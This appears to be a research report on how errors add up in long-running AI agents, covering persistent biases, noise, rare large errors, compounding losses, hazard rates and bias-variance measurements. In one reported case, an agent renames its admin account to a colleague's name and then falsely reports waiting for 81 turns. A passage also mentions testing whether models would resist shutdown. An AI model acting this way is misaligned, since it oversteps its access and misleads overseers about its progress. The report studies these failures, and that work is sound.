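# Small Persistent Biases and Rare Large Errors in Long-Running AI Agents

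## Small biases, random noise and rare large errors

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, that works on a task by choosing an action, receiving the result and then choosing the next action. An action may be a search, an edit to a file, a message or a payment. Each round is a step, and the whole sequence of steps on one task is a run (many papers say "trajectory").

An agent that works through hundreds or thousands of steps can lose value in two ways. It can make many choices that are slightly biased in the same direction, each too small an error to notice, or it can do nearly everything well and occasionally make a large mistake. Which of these does more damage affects what developers should test for and which monitors are worth running. Comparing them requires first distinguishing the types of error, because researchers who study long runs use the same few words, especially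 "drift", for errors that behave quite differently.

### How long runs have become

A task's horizon is its length, which can be measured in several units. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of about 1,500 papers on long tasks, counts the decisions or actions that a task requires. The number of steps in an actual run is a poor measure of this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) notes that repeated failures can make a task of twenty operations take eighty, so a long log is often a sign that something went wrong.

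The best-known measure, described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is instead based on how long tasks take people. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, pays skilled people to do a set of mostly software tasks, times them, and has agents attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's November update on public models,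 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's earlier analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, posted on the forum LessWrong, and included the uncertainty in human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the jump from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks much easier for AI models than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important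 Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts that the numbers carry over to real work. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reports for work inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's.

METR acknowledges another limitation that matters more for how errors add up. A time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent keeps working. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could split them up. So a job can take many steps and still count as short on METR's scale, and a small bias can accumulate over those steps.

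### A purchasing agent

An agent that buys supplies for a company might place a thousand orders. Each order is an easy task in which the agent reads the request, collects quotes, picks a supplier and pays.

Suppose the agent tends to accept the first reasonable quote and so pays slightly too much every time. A manager who checks any one order will find nothing wrong, because the price is within the normal range, the supplier is reputable, and the goods arrived. The manager can detect the loss only by comparing total spending with what it should have been.

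Suppose instead that the agent pays a little too much on some orders and a little too little on others, with no pattern. Many of its orders look like the first agent's. Over all thousand orders, though, the bargains largely offset the overpayments, so the company spends close to what a perfect buyer would have spent.

A different agent gets almost every price right but once in a while places a ruinous order, such as a large deposit to a supplier that does not exist. Anyone who looks at that order will see the problem at once, but the money may be gone before anyone looks.

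Which agent leaves the company worst off depends on the size of the overpayment, how often the ruinous order comes and how much that order costs. Losses can come in small or large pieces, and the errors behind them can repeat in the same direction or fall at random. All four combinations occur, so a single scale from small steady losses to large random ones can't describe every case.

| | Errors share a direction | Errors fall at random |
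|---|---|---|
| Small | The agent pays slightly too much on every order. | The agent pays a little over the right price on some orders and a little under it on others. |
| Large | Whenever a supplier quotes by the case, the agent reads the figure as a price per item and buys far too much. | Once in a long while the agent misplaces a decimal point, and orders ten times what the company needs or a tenth of it. |

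The top left cell is a persistent bias, or tilt, which is a small deviation in the same direction across many choices. The top right is noise. Rare large errors, meaning infrequent single actions that do great or irreversible damage, can sit in either cell of the bottom row, though people tend to forget the bottom left. The agent that misreads case prices may do so only twice in a thousand orders, but it will do so every time it gets such a quote, and always at the company's expense. A tester who knows the trigger can reproduce this mistake at will, unlike the slipped decimal point.

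The noise in the top row cancels less reliably than the purchasing story suggests, because random errors cancel only where an error in one direction makes up for an error in the other. This works for prices, since a euro too little on one order makes up for a euro too much on another. But if the agent orders slightly too much toner one month and slightly too little the next, the average is right, and the company has still paid for storage in the first month and for idle printers in the second. Noise alone can also wear away an agent's chance of finishing its task over many steps, so a gradual loss doesn't prove that the agent has a persistent bias.

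### Tilts, drifts and chains

Errors that lean one way can also differ in how they begin. The purchasing agent may overpay from the first order, perhaps because its training left it too agreeable towards sellers. It may instead bargain properly at first and become laxer as the record of past purchases it consults fills up with high prices. This is a drift, a tilt that appears or grows during a run or a deployment. Finally, the agent may copy one wrong figure into its price list early on and judge every later quote against that figure. This is a chain, in which one error causes the next, and correcting that single entry would end it.

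A drift and a chain can look identical in the accounts, with fair prices up to some point and overpayment after it. Restarting the agent from scratch several times would usually tell them apart. The drift should come back because its cause is still there, but the wrong figure that started the chain probably would not. If another wrong figure took its place, it might be too low, in which case the agent would turn down every fair offer and the warehouse would run empty.

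Wang and colleagues describe a chain of errors from a released log. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. Logged in to the company chat as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. Only two actions in the whole run changed anything outside the agent, the renaming and the misdirected message, and the waiting followed from them. A count of useless steps would include more than eighty of the same kind, which could easily be mistaken for evidence of a persistent bias.

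Much of the literature uses "drift" for small biases, random noise and large errors alike. *Agent Drift* (2026) uses it for behaviour that degrades over long interactions, and projects from simulation a 42% fall in task success. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) uses it for variation among single-turn outputs, which is noise and doesn't involve a long run. Within two sentences, the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes small deviations that accumulate, an early mistake that shifts later decisions, and a process that "reinforces the drift over time".

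The oddest case is mathematical. An appendix to *Enhancing Table Reasoning with Deterministic Table-State Rewards* (2026) asks how an agent's "drifts" harm its performance. Write Y<sub>S</sub> for the loss after S steps. The proof assumes that another step leaves the expected loss where it was,

E[Y<sub>S</sub> | Y<sub>S−1</sub>] = Y<sub>S−1</sub>,

and concludes that the variance of the loss can never shrink as the run goes on. That is correct, but under this assumption the average loss does not grow at all. Only the spread between lucky and unlucky runs can. In probability theory, a process of this kind is precisely one without drift.

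*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) reports that each step an agent takes off the usual path to a solution makes its next step 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off the path too. This number, which the paper calls a drift coefficient, measures how much an agent that has strayed tends to keep straying. It does not show whether the agent strays the same way every time, and there is no particular reason to expect that it does, since the paper traces the first departure to random sampling (the element of chance in how a language model picks its words). *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a framework for measuring reliability, also treats errors within a run as positively correlated, on the ground that confusion tends to last. Errors can cluster heavily within each run and still point in no consistent direction across runs. The word "bias" is used loosely too. *SAGE* (2026), which deals with long symbolic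 reasoning, uses "compounding bias" for small deviations that accumulate because feedback comes only at the end, but deviations with no consistent direction can accumulate just as well in this way.

Writers recommend different remedies for drift depending on what they mean by it. If drift means random variation, the natural remedy is to make the model's output less random, but for an agent that overpays on every order, this makes the overpayment more consistent. If it means decay over time, the natural remedy is to clear the agent's memory now and then, which returns the agent to its starting state, including any bias it started with. If it means a chain of errors in which each leads to the next, the natural remedy is to catch the first one, but the errors from a constant bias don't depend on a first error.

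They can also differ on whether anything is wrong. A researcher looking for decline will compare the agent's last hundred orders with its first hundred, find the same slight overpayment in both, and correctly report no drift, even though the company has lost money on every order.

### The need for a reference

An agent overpays only relative to a price it should have paid. Every bias is relative to some reference in this way, so whether an agent is biased can depend on which reference is used. An agent that regularly picks a more expensive supplier because that supplier delivers on time is biased if the standard is the lowest price, but its choice may be right if the standard is total cost, including the cost of delays.

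The most demanding reference is the optimal policy, meaning what a buyer with the right objective would have done with the agent's information. It puts a cost on every deviation, but hardly anyone knows the optimal policy outside simulations. A simple rule, such as taking the lowest of three quotes, is easier to come by. Anyone can work out what following the rule would have cost, though a departure from it may be good judgement. A third approach is to show the agent the same two offers again in the opposite order. If it picks whichever comes first both times, the order has affected its choice, and we can tell this without knowing the fair price. However, this test doesn't measure how much the bias costs, which may be almost nothing when the two offers are nearly equal, even if the preference for the first is strong.

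The same need arises when developers try to fix the problem. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* argues that without a measured baseline, developers cannot tell whether a remedy has reduced random variation or only hidden it. For a persistent bias, the baseline must be more than a record of the agent's past behaviour, because an agent that has always overpaid matches that record.

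### What a pass-or-fail score leaves out

Many benchmarks score a run as a pass or a fail. If passing means that all the goods arrived within budget, the agent that overpays on every order passes. Wang and colleagues borrow terms from the engineering of dependable computers, where a fault is a candidate cause of an error, an error is a deviation in the state of the system, and a failure is a violation of the system's specification. In these terms, overpaying slightly while staying within budget is an error that does not become a failure.

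Software benchmarks show the same gap. In SWE-bench, models try to fix real reported problems in code. Chen and colleagues cite work finding that nearly 30% of the fixes that passed the tests behaved differently from the fix a human had written. Those fixes were not necessarily worse, but the score doesn't reflect the difference. METR's tasks have success criteria that a program can check, and METR found that agents perform substantially worse when it grades their work as a whole instead.

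Tests miss rare large errors for another reason. METR gives each agent six attempts at each task and reports the horizons at which it succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and very short ones. A mistake that happens once in several thousand runs will most likely not appear in a test of about a thousand. If it does, it counts as one failure, the same as a missing file.

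A success rate also does not distinguish consistent failure from random failure. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its overall success rate of about 50% would be the same if it had an even chance of success on every task. Only repeated attempts at the same tasks show that much of the failure is systematic, and even they do not show whether the agent fails in the same way each time.

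The textbook theory of long runs ignores the size of errors. If each step goes wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the chance of completing n steps without an error is (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>, which falls exponentially as n grows. Chen and colleagues call this a useful null model that real agents depart from, for instance because some runs go fine and others derail completely. The formula counts an order at a slightly high price and a deposit to a nonexistent supplier as one wrong step each. Comparing the two requires a score that adds up across steps, and for a purchasing agent the obvious one is money.

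## When steady small losses outweigh rare large ones in theory

Suppose one purchasing agent has three faults at once. It pays d dollars too much on the average order. Its prices also scatter around that average with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of s dollars, independently from one order to the next. And every order has a probability p of containing a large error, which costs L. Over n orders the average total loss is

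n·d + n·p·L.

The noise does not appear in this sum because its average is zero, but it makes the total uncertain. The variances of independent errors add, so after n orders the noise has a variance of n·s² and a standard deviation of s√n. The tilt grows in proportion to n and the noise only in proportion to √n, so any tilt, however small, exceeds the typical effect of the noise after (s/d)² orders.

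As a run gets longer, a small bias matters more relative to noise but not relative to rare large errors, because the expected losses from the bias and from the errors both grow in proportion to the number of orders, n. Whether the run has ten orders or ten thousand, the bias has the larger expected loss if the loss it causes per order, d, is greater than p·L, the probability of a rare error on each order times the loss from that error.

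### A thousand orders

If the agent overpays by an average of $0.50 an order, with noise of $5, and makes a $1,000 error once in 2,000 orders, then the steady loss per order (d) and the expected loss per order from rare errors (p·L) are both $0.50.

| Orders | Cost of the tilt | Spread of the noise | Average cost of large errors | Runs with no large error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $5 | $16 | $5 | 99.5% |
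| 100 | $50 | $50 | $50 | 95% |
| 1,000 | $500 | $158 | $500 | 61% |
| 10,000 | $5,000 | $500 | $5,000 | 0.7% |

Over 1,000 orders, the tilt and the large errors cost the same on average, but hardly any run resembles the average. About 61% of runs have no large error, 30% have exactly one and 9% have two or more, while every run has the tilt. A company choosing between an agent with only the tilt and an agent with only the large errors would usually save money with the second, but in 39% of runs it would lose at least twice as much as with the first. The better choice depends on whether the company can absorb a bad run.

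Whether an error counts as rare also depends on the number of orders. Over 200,000 orders, the agent will make about 100 large errors, and their total cost will fall within about 20% of $100,000 95% of the time. At that volume, large errors are a running cost, as shoplifting is for a supermarket chain.

Total noise grows with the square root of the number of orders only if the noise on each order is independent, and even a slight correlation can make it grow much faster. If the noise on any two orders in a run has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the total over n orders is s√(n(1 + (n − 1)ρ)). With ρ at 0.01, the spread over 1,000 orders rises from $158 to $524, which is more than the tilt. In effect, the agent then has a small bias in each run, upward in some runs and downward in others, and a single run isn't enough to distinguish this from a persistent bias.

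Large errors can cluster in a few runs without changing the average cost. Suppose nine runs in ten have no large errors, and in the tenth each order has a 1-in-200 chance of one. The average cost is still $500 a run, but 90% of runs contain no large error, up from 61%. So a high share of clean runs is weak evidence that the average loss is low.

All these figures also depend on opposite errors cancelling. Where they do not, as with the toner orders, it may be better to assume that a deviation of x costs c·x². The average cost per order is then c(d² + s²), where d is the average deviation and s is the spread. For an agent that orders half a cartridge too many on average, with a spread of five, the noise accounts for 99% of the cost. A small bias therefore adds little to the cost as long as deviations don't carry over from month to month. If the surplus accumulates in a stockroom, the cost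 depends on the accumulated deviation, whose mean square after n orders is (n·d)² + n·s², and the bias dominates again in a long run.

### Compounding returns

An agent that trades with a fund puts the proceeds of each trade into the next, so its losses compound. A bias that costs 0.1% of the fund at every step leaves 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37%, of what an unbiased agent would have after 1,000 steps. The loss is about 63%, rather than the 100% that simple addition would give, because each 0.1% is taken from what the earlier losses left.

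Compounding makes large errors worse relative to small ones. An agent that halves the fund with probability 1 in 500 at each step also loses 0.1% per step on average, and across many runs it too leaves an average of 37% of the fund. But the typical run has two halvings and ends with 25%. The average is higher mainly because 14% of runs have no halvings.

Noise also stops being harmless. If every step raises or lowers the fund by 5% with equal chance, the average over all runs stays at 100%. But one rise and one fall together leave 1.05 × 0.95, or 99.75%, so a run of 1,000 steps with equal numbers of rises and falls ends with 29%. In the typical run, this unbiased noise does more damage than the 0.1% tilt.

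The quantity to compare in such cases is the average logarithm of the growth factor, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. A small tilt of d (as a fraction of the fund) lowers this average by about d per step, and noise of s lowers it by about s²/2. A large error that destroys a fraction f of the fund with probability p per step lowers it by −p·ln(1 − f), which grows without limit as f approaches 1. In the examples above, the reduction per step is 0.100% for the tilt, 0.125% for the noise and 0.139% for the halvings. A developer who compared only average losses would find the tilt and the halvings equally bad and the noise harmless.

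### Errors that end the run

When f equals 1, the fund loses everything and cannot recover. Something similar can happen to the purchasing agent. Suppose its large error leads the bank to freeze the account, blocking all further orders, and each completed order is worth $10 to the company. The agent will then complete about 787 of its 1,000 orders on average. Not counting the $1,000 itself, the 213 missing orders are worth $2,130, more than four times the cost of the tilt.

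Here the length of the run determines which fault is worse. If the account freezes at a random point, the company loses half the run on average, and the chance of a freeze is roughly proportional to the run's length. The expected loss therefore grows at first with the square of the number of orders. For 100 orders it is $25, half the cost of the tilt. The two losses are equal at a little over 200 orders, and in longer runs the rare error is worse.

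A small persistent bias can also end a run if the agent has a fixed budget. An agent with $300 to spare that loses an average of $0.50 an order will run out after about 600 orders, give or take a few hundred because of the noise. Its log will show an abrupt failure on an order that was no worse than the ones before it, so an investigator who looks only at the last step will miss the cause.

Many errors become fatal only if nobody corrects them in time. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly. Without recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance per step of becoming clean again, about 60% survive. They chose these numbers for illustration rather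 than measuring them. Still, the model gives a reason to ask both how often an agent makes mistakes and how quickly it notices them.

### Heavy tails

Large errors also vary in size, and the worst may cause many times the usual loss. Statisticians often describe such losses with a Pareto distribution, in which the probability that an error causes a loss greater than x is (m/x)<sup>α</sup>, where m is the smallest possible loss. The smaller α is, the heavier the tail.

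If the average stays at $1,000 and α is 1.1, the smallest error costs $91 and half of all errors cost less than $171. Only one error in 176 costs more than $10,000, but those errors account for 62% of the average. The agent makes one large error in 2,000 orders, so an error above $10,000 occurs about once in 350,000 orders.

A company that audits 100,000 orders will find around 50 large errors, and there is a 75% chance that none will exceed $10,000. In that case, the company will probably estimate the average cost of a large error at less than $400, or less than $0.20 per order. It will conclude that the tilt, at $0.50 per order, is the bigger problem, although the two are equal. A company can get this comparison wrong even with a large, careful audit, usually by underestimating the cost of rare errors.

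If α is 1 or less, the average cost of an error is infinite, so comparing d with p·L makes no sense. In practice something always caps the loss, such as the account balance, and the expected loss then depends heavily on the cap. With α at 1.1, a rule that limits the loss on any one order to $10,000 would cut the expected cost of large errors from $0.50 to $0.22 an order. The rule would not reduce the loss from the tilt, because each fifty-cent overpayment is far below the limit.

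### Many copies of one agent

Suppose a company runs 100 copies of the same agent, and each places 1,000 orders. If they all overpay by an average of $0.50 per order, the shared bias costs $50,000 in total, while independent noise has a spread of only $1,581. If each copy instead had its own bias, equally likely to be $0.50 too high or too low, most of the effect would cancel, leaving a spread of about $5,000. Using different agents provides some of this protection, much more than using copies of one model.

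How predictable the losses from large errors are depends on whether the copies make them together. If the copies err independently, the company can expect about 50 large errors costing $50,000 in total, with a standard deviation of about $7,000. The company can predict this total even though it can't predict any single copy's losses.

Now suppose the errors have a common trigger, such as a big supplier that starts quoting prices by the case, and each time the copies place an order there is a 1 in 2,000 chance that it affects all of them at once. The average loss is still $50,000, but running more copies does nothing to spread the risk. The company has a 61% chance of losing nothing to large errors, a 30% chance of losing $100,000, and a 9% chance of losing $200,000 or more.

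Partly shared errors have much of the same effect. If the losses of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, then M copies average out their fluctuations only as well as M/(1 + (M − 1)ρ) independent copies would. For 100 copies and a correlation of 0.1, that is about nine. There is some evidence from monitoring that copies do share errors. In an experiment cited by Chen and colleagues, three different monitors improved detection 2.4 times as much as three copies of the same monitor, for equal computing power.

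### Errors that lead to more errors

So far, d and p have stayed the same from the first order to the last. But an agent's own mistakes may change them, because each action affects the situation in which the agent takes the next one.

The classic analysis of this comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert from recordings of what the expert did. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a result that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Suppose the learner picks a wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, and no step can cost more than 1. Over T steps the learner's total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as

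T²·ε.

The square arises because one wrong action can take the learner into a situation that the expert never entered. The recordings contain no guidance for that situation, so the learner may go wrong on every remaining step. There are roughly T chances to make the first mistake and up to T steps remaining after it, so the extra loss can grow with T². For 1,000 steps and a mistake rate of one in 10,000, the bound is 100 mistakes, compared with an average of 0.1 for a learner that stayed in familiar situations.

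The bound is tight up to a constant factor, as an example that Ross and colleagues take from Kääriäinen illustrates. A program predicts a sequence from its own previous output, and a single error inverts every later prediction until another error inverts them back. The expected number of wrong outputs is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)<sup>T+1</sup>)/(4ε) + 1/2,

which comes to about 47 for the same 1,000 steps.

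The bound is much lower if mistakes are recoverable. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the learner errs with probability ε in the situations it actually reaches, its extra cost is at most u·T·ε. In the example, with u = 5, this limit is 0.5 instead of 100. A wrong order that the supplier will take back has a small u, and so does one bad price. But a wrong figure in the price list may distort every later purchase, so its u can be as large as the number of steps left in the run.

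Neither bound requires the errors to share a direction. A random error followed by a long chain of further errors can cause more loss than a persistent bias, whose additive loss grows only in proportion to T. Losses that accelerate during a run are therefore evidence of feedback or drift, but not of a bias present from the start.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learner acts, an expert says what to do in each situation the learner reaches, and the learner is retrained with those answers added to its training data. This way, it is also taught how to recover from its own mistakes. For a suitable number of rounds, DAgger guarantees the linear bound plus a constant.

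Later work suggests that quadratic growth is not inevitable. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied the same copying from recordings, but trained the learner with the logarithmic loss, which penalises it for giving a low probability to what the expert did. They bound how far the learner's whole runs differ from the expert's, instead of counting wrong steps separately. If the expert is deterministic and the learner applies one policy at every step, the learner's shortfall grows only linearly with the horizon when every step carries a reward, and does not grow with the horizon when the total reward has a fixed range. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with the total reward kept in a fixed range, the shortfall did not rise as the runs became longer.

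Quadratic growth remains possible in two cases. The first is when the learner has a separate policy for each step, which doesn't apply to language models because they use the same weights throughout. The second is when the expert's choices are partly random and no condition similar to recoverability holds. This case could apply to AI agents, since people who write text or use computers are rarely deterministic. The theory also assumes that some setting of the model would reproduce the expert exactly. Foster and colleagues therefore show that compounding errors are avoidable under favourable conditions, but only experiments can determine whether a given agent suffers from them.

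### Does the chance of failure stay constant?

The simplest assumption about real agents is that errors do not feed back. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in the time a person would need. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics concerned with when things fail, calls the chance of failing at a given moment the hazard. A constant hazard gives an agent a half-life, as for a radioactive atom. If h is its 50% time horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is

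S(t) = 2<sup>−t/h</sup>.

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through one day's work has a 25% chance of getting through two. The purchasing agent fits this model if any large error counts as failure. Its half-life, the number of orders it has a 50% chance of completing without a large error, is about 1,386. The tilt has no half-life because it causes small, steady losses rather than a failure at a particular moment.

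Ord's explanation was that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. Under this model, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about a seventieth, and the 99.9% horizon about a seven-hundredth.

METR's data fitted the first of these only roughly. The original version of its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) put 80% horizons at about a fifth of 50% horizons. People did not fit the model well either. They succeeded at about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half, which under the model implies 6% at twelve hours, but they succeeded at more than 20% of tasks that long.

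In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis. New fits to METR's data used a Weibull curve,

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)<sup>k</sup>),

in which the hazard is constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is below 1 and rises if it is above. Every model had a k below 1, mostly around 0.6, and people had about 0.37. This matters most for high reliability. With k at 0.6 the 99% horizon is about 1/1,160 of the 50% horizon, where a constant hazard would make it 1/70. But METR's own type of curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long. Ord concluded that these horizons are deeply uncertain, which leaves the probability of rare failures, the p in the purchasing example, uncertain too.

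If the hazard falls during a task, an agent becomes less likely to fail in each further hour. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot establish this. Suppose half of all tasks carry a constant 50% risk of failure per hour and the other half a constant 5% risk. Then 27.5% of runs fail in the first hour, 20.5% of the survivors fail in the second and 14.8% of the remaining ones fail in the third. The hazard seems to fall because runs on the hard tasks tend to fail early, leaving mostly runs on easy tasks. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proves that curves like METR's, when they are shallow enough, are compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or even rises within each task.

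Repeated runs of the same task are more informative because they show how much tasks differ. Zhao used them to reanalyse METR's data and found no evidence of a falling hazard, and signs of a rising one for some of the strongest models. This interpretation also assumes that the first hour of a long task is as easy as a one-hour task.

More direct tests record whether each step is right. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. Each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best model tested this way, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes.

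The models' accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues scored each addition separately, whatever total the model had started from, so the decline was not just one wrong total carried forward. They then replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were on turn 100. Because the researchers inserted the errors themselves, task difficulty cannot explain this result, though it can explain a good deal in ordinary logs. Wang and colleagues cite a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Hard tasks may have caused both the first failure and the later ones.

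Larger models were just as prone to this effect, but versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering were not, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning makes such models pursue success instead of continuing the earlier pattern, or that dropping their earlier reasoning from the record lets them consider each turn anew. Language models can therefore avoid the feedback, at least in this task.

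System design also matters. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) tested a multi-agent system called MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. The error rate per step stayed stable as the number of disks increased. If errors are independent, a system needs an error rate of about 7 in 10 million per step to have an even chance of completing a million steps without a mistake, and that rate must not rise during the run.

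Zhao tested the remaining assumption, that a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, worked through chains of small calculations, each using the previous result. Each problem had a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. The model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued. If steps were independent, the short-version result would imply a 76% success rate over all 48 steps, but in the long version the model got even the first 24 right only 72% of the time.

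The main cause appeared to be the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, though they added only 144 tokens (the word fragments that models read). When Zhao gave the model the correct result of step 24 and set the second half as a new task, the error rate returned to roughly that of a short task. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop between tasks of 48 and 96 steps. These were arithmetic exercises for two fairly small models, and agents that use tools may behave differently. If they behave the same way, a developer who measures d or p on short tests and multiplies by the number of steps will underestimate the losses in a long run, whether they come from a persistent bias or from rare errors.

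## Experiments that split agents' errors into consistent and inconsistent parts

The simplest way to find out whether an agent's errors repeat is to give it the same task many times. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) did this with models from 2025 in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They wanted to forecast whether much more capable AI will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. Errors became less consistent the longer a model reasoned or acted, and the team concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents. The measurements are useful, but they only weakly support the forecast, partly because what the paper calls bias is not the same as the small, persistent bias discussed in this report.

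### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

The method comes from statistics, where an average squared error splits exactly into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance.

Bias is the distance between the average outcome and the right one, and variance is the spread of the outcomes around their average. Statisticians usually retrain a model several times and compare the versions. Hägele and colleagues kept each model fixed and compared repeated attempts at the same question. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

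error-incoherence = Σ Variance / Σ Error,

where the sums run over all questions. At 0 every error repeats exactly, and at 1 none of the error is consistent.

Under the Brier score, one of three scoring rules in the paper, an answer to a multiple-choice question becomes a list with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for each of the others. The error is the squared distance between this list and the list for the correct answer. If a question has four options and A is correct, answering B, C or D always gives an error of 2.

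| Answers in ten attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A once, B nine times | 1.80 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 10% |
| A once, and B, C and D three times each | 1.80 | 1.08 | 0.72 | 40% |
| A nine times, B once | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The first two models are equally inaccurate, but the first tends to give the same wrong answer. The third is nearly always right, and most of its small error is variance.

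For coding tasks, if an agent's code passes a test in a fraction p of runs, the error on that test is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is then p. Over many tests, it is roughly the chance that the agent would pass if it retried the test behind a randomly chosen failure.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. Each model made at least 30 attempts at each question. For GPQA, a set of hard science problems, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge, they used ten random sets of worked examples in the prompt, with three attempts per set. Coding agents attempted each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified 30 times, with up to 250 messages per run. The models also answered questions about attitudes relevant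 to safety, such as whether they would resist being switched off. For these, the target was the answer that the test's makers had labelled as aligned.

In all these settings, error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. On SWE-bench, o3-mini's error-incoherence started lowest and rose most steeply, while o4-mini's started highest and rose less steeply.

Harder questions take more reasoning, so difficulty could explain why longer reasoning goes with higher error-incoherence. To control for this, the team split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer one. This rules out difficulty as the explanation, but the inconsistency could still come from the questions, since some may allow a plausible short argument for only one answer and plausible long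 arguments for several. Longer reasoning doesn't seem harmful in itself, since a larger reasoning budget slightly lowered error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

The results for model size are mixed. On easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence. On the hardest questions, it rose with size because bias fell faster than variance, though the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar rise on the hardest questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than size did.

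Model size had its clearest effect in an artificial task. Hägele and colleagues trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. Each model then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. They interpret this as models learning the right goal before learning to pursue it reliably.

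However, these models always chose their most likely output, so the same starting point always led to the same path. The variance must therefore come from differences between starting points. A model that makes exactly the same error every time it starts from a given point would still count as inconsistent in this experiment.

In a last experiment, the team collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias did not change. So if variance makes up 90% of an error, averaging 32 answers removes 87% of the error, and bias makes up 78% of what remains. Hägele and colleagues point out that agents can seldom use averaging, because they usually can't reset the world and act again.

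### How accuracy affects the measure

A model that is right nine times in ten has high error-incoherence, as in the table above, and the effect is stronger under the logarithmic scoring rule behind the paper's main results. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, ran made-up answers through the original code. A model that was right in 8 of 9 attempts scored 1.000, the maximum, while one that gave the same wrong answer in 8 of 9 attempts scored 0.125. The rule averages the logarithms of the probabilities, which makes the "average answer" almost identical to the most common one. If the most common answer is correct, there is practically no bias, and the whole error counts as variance.

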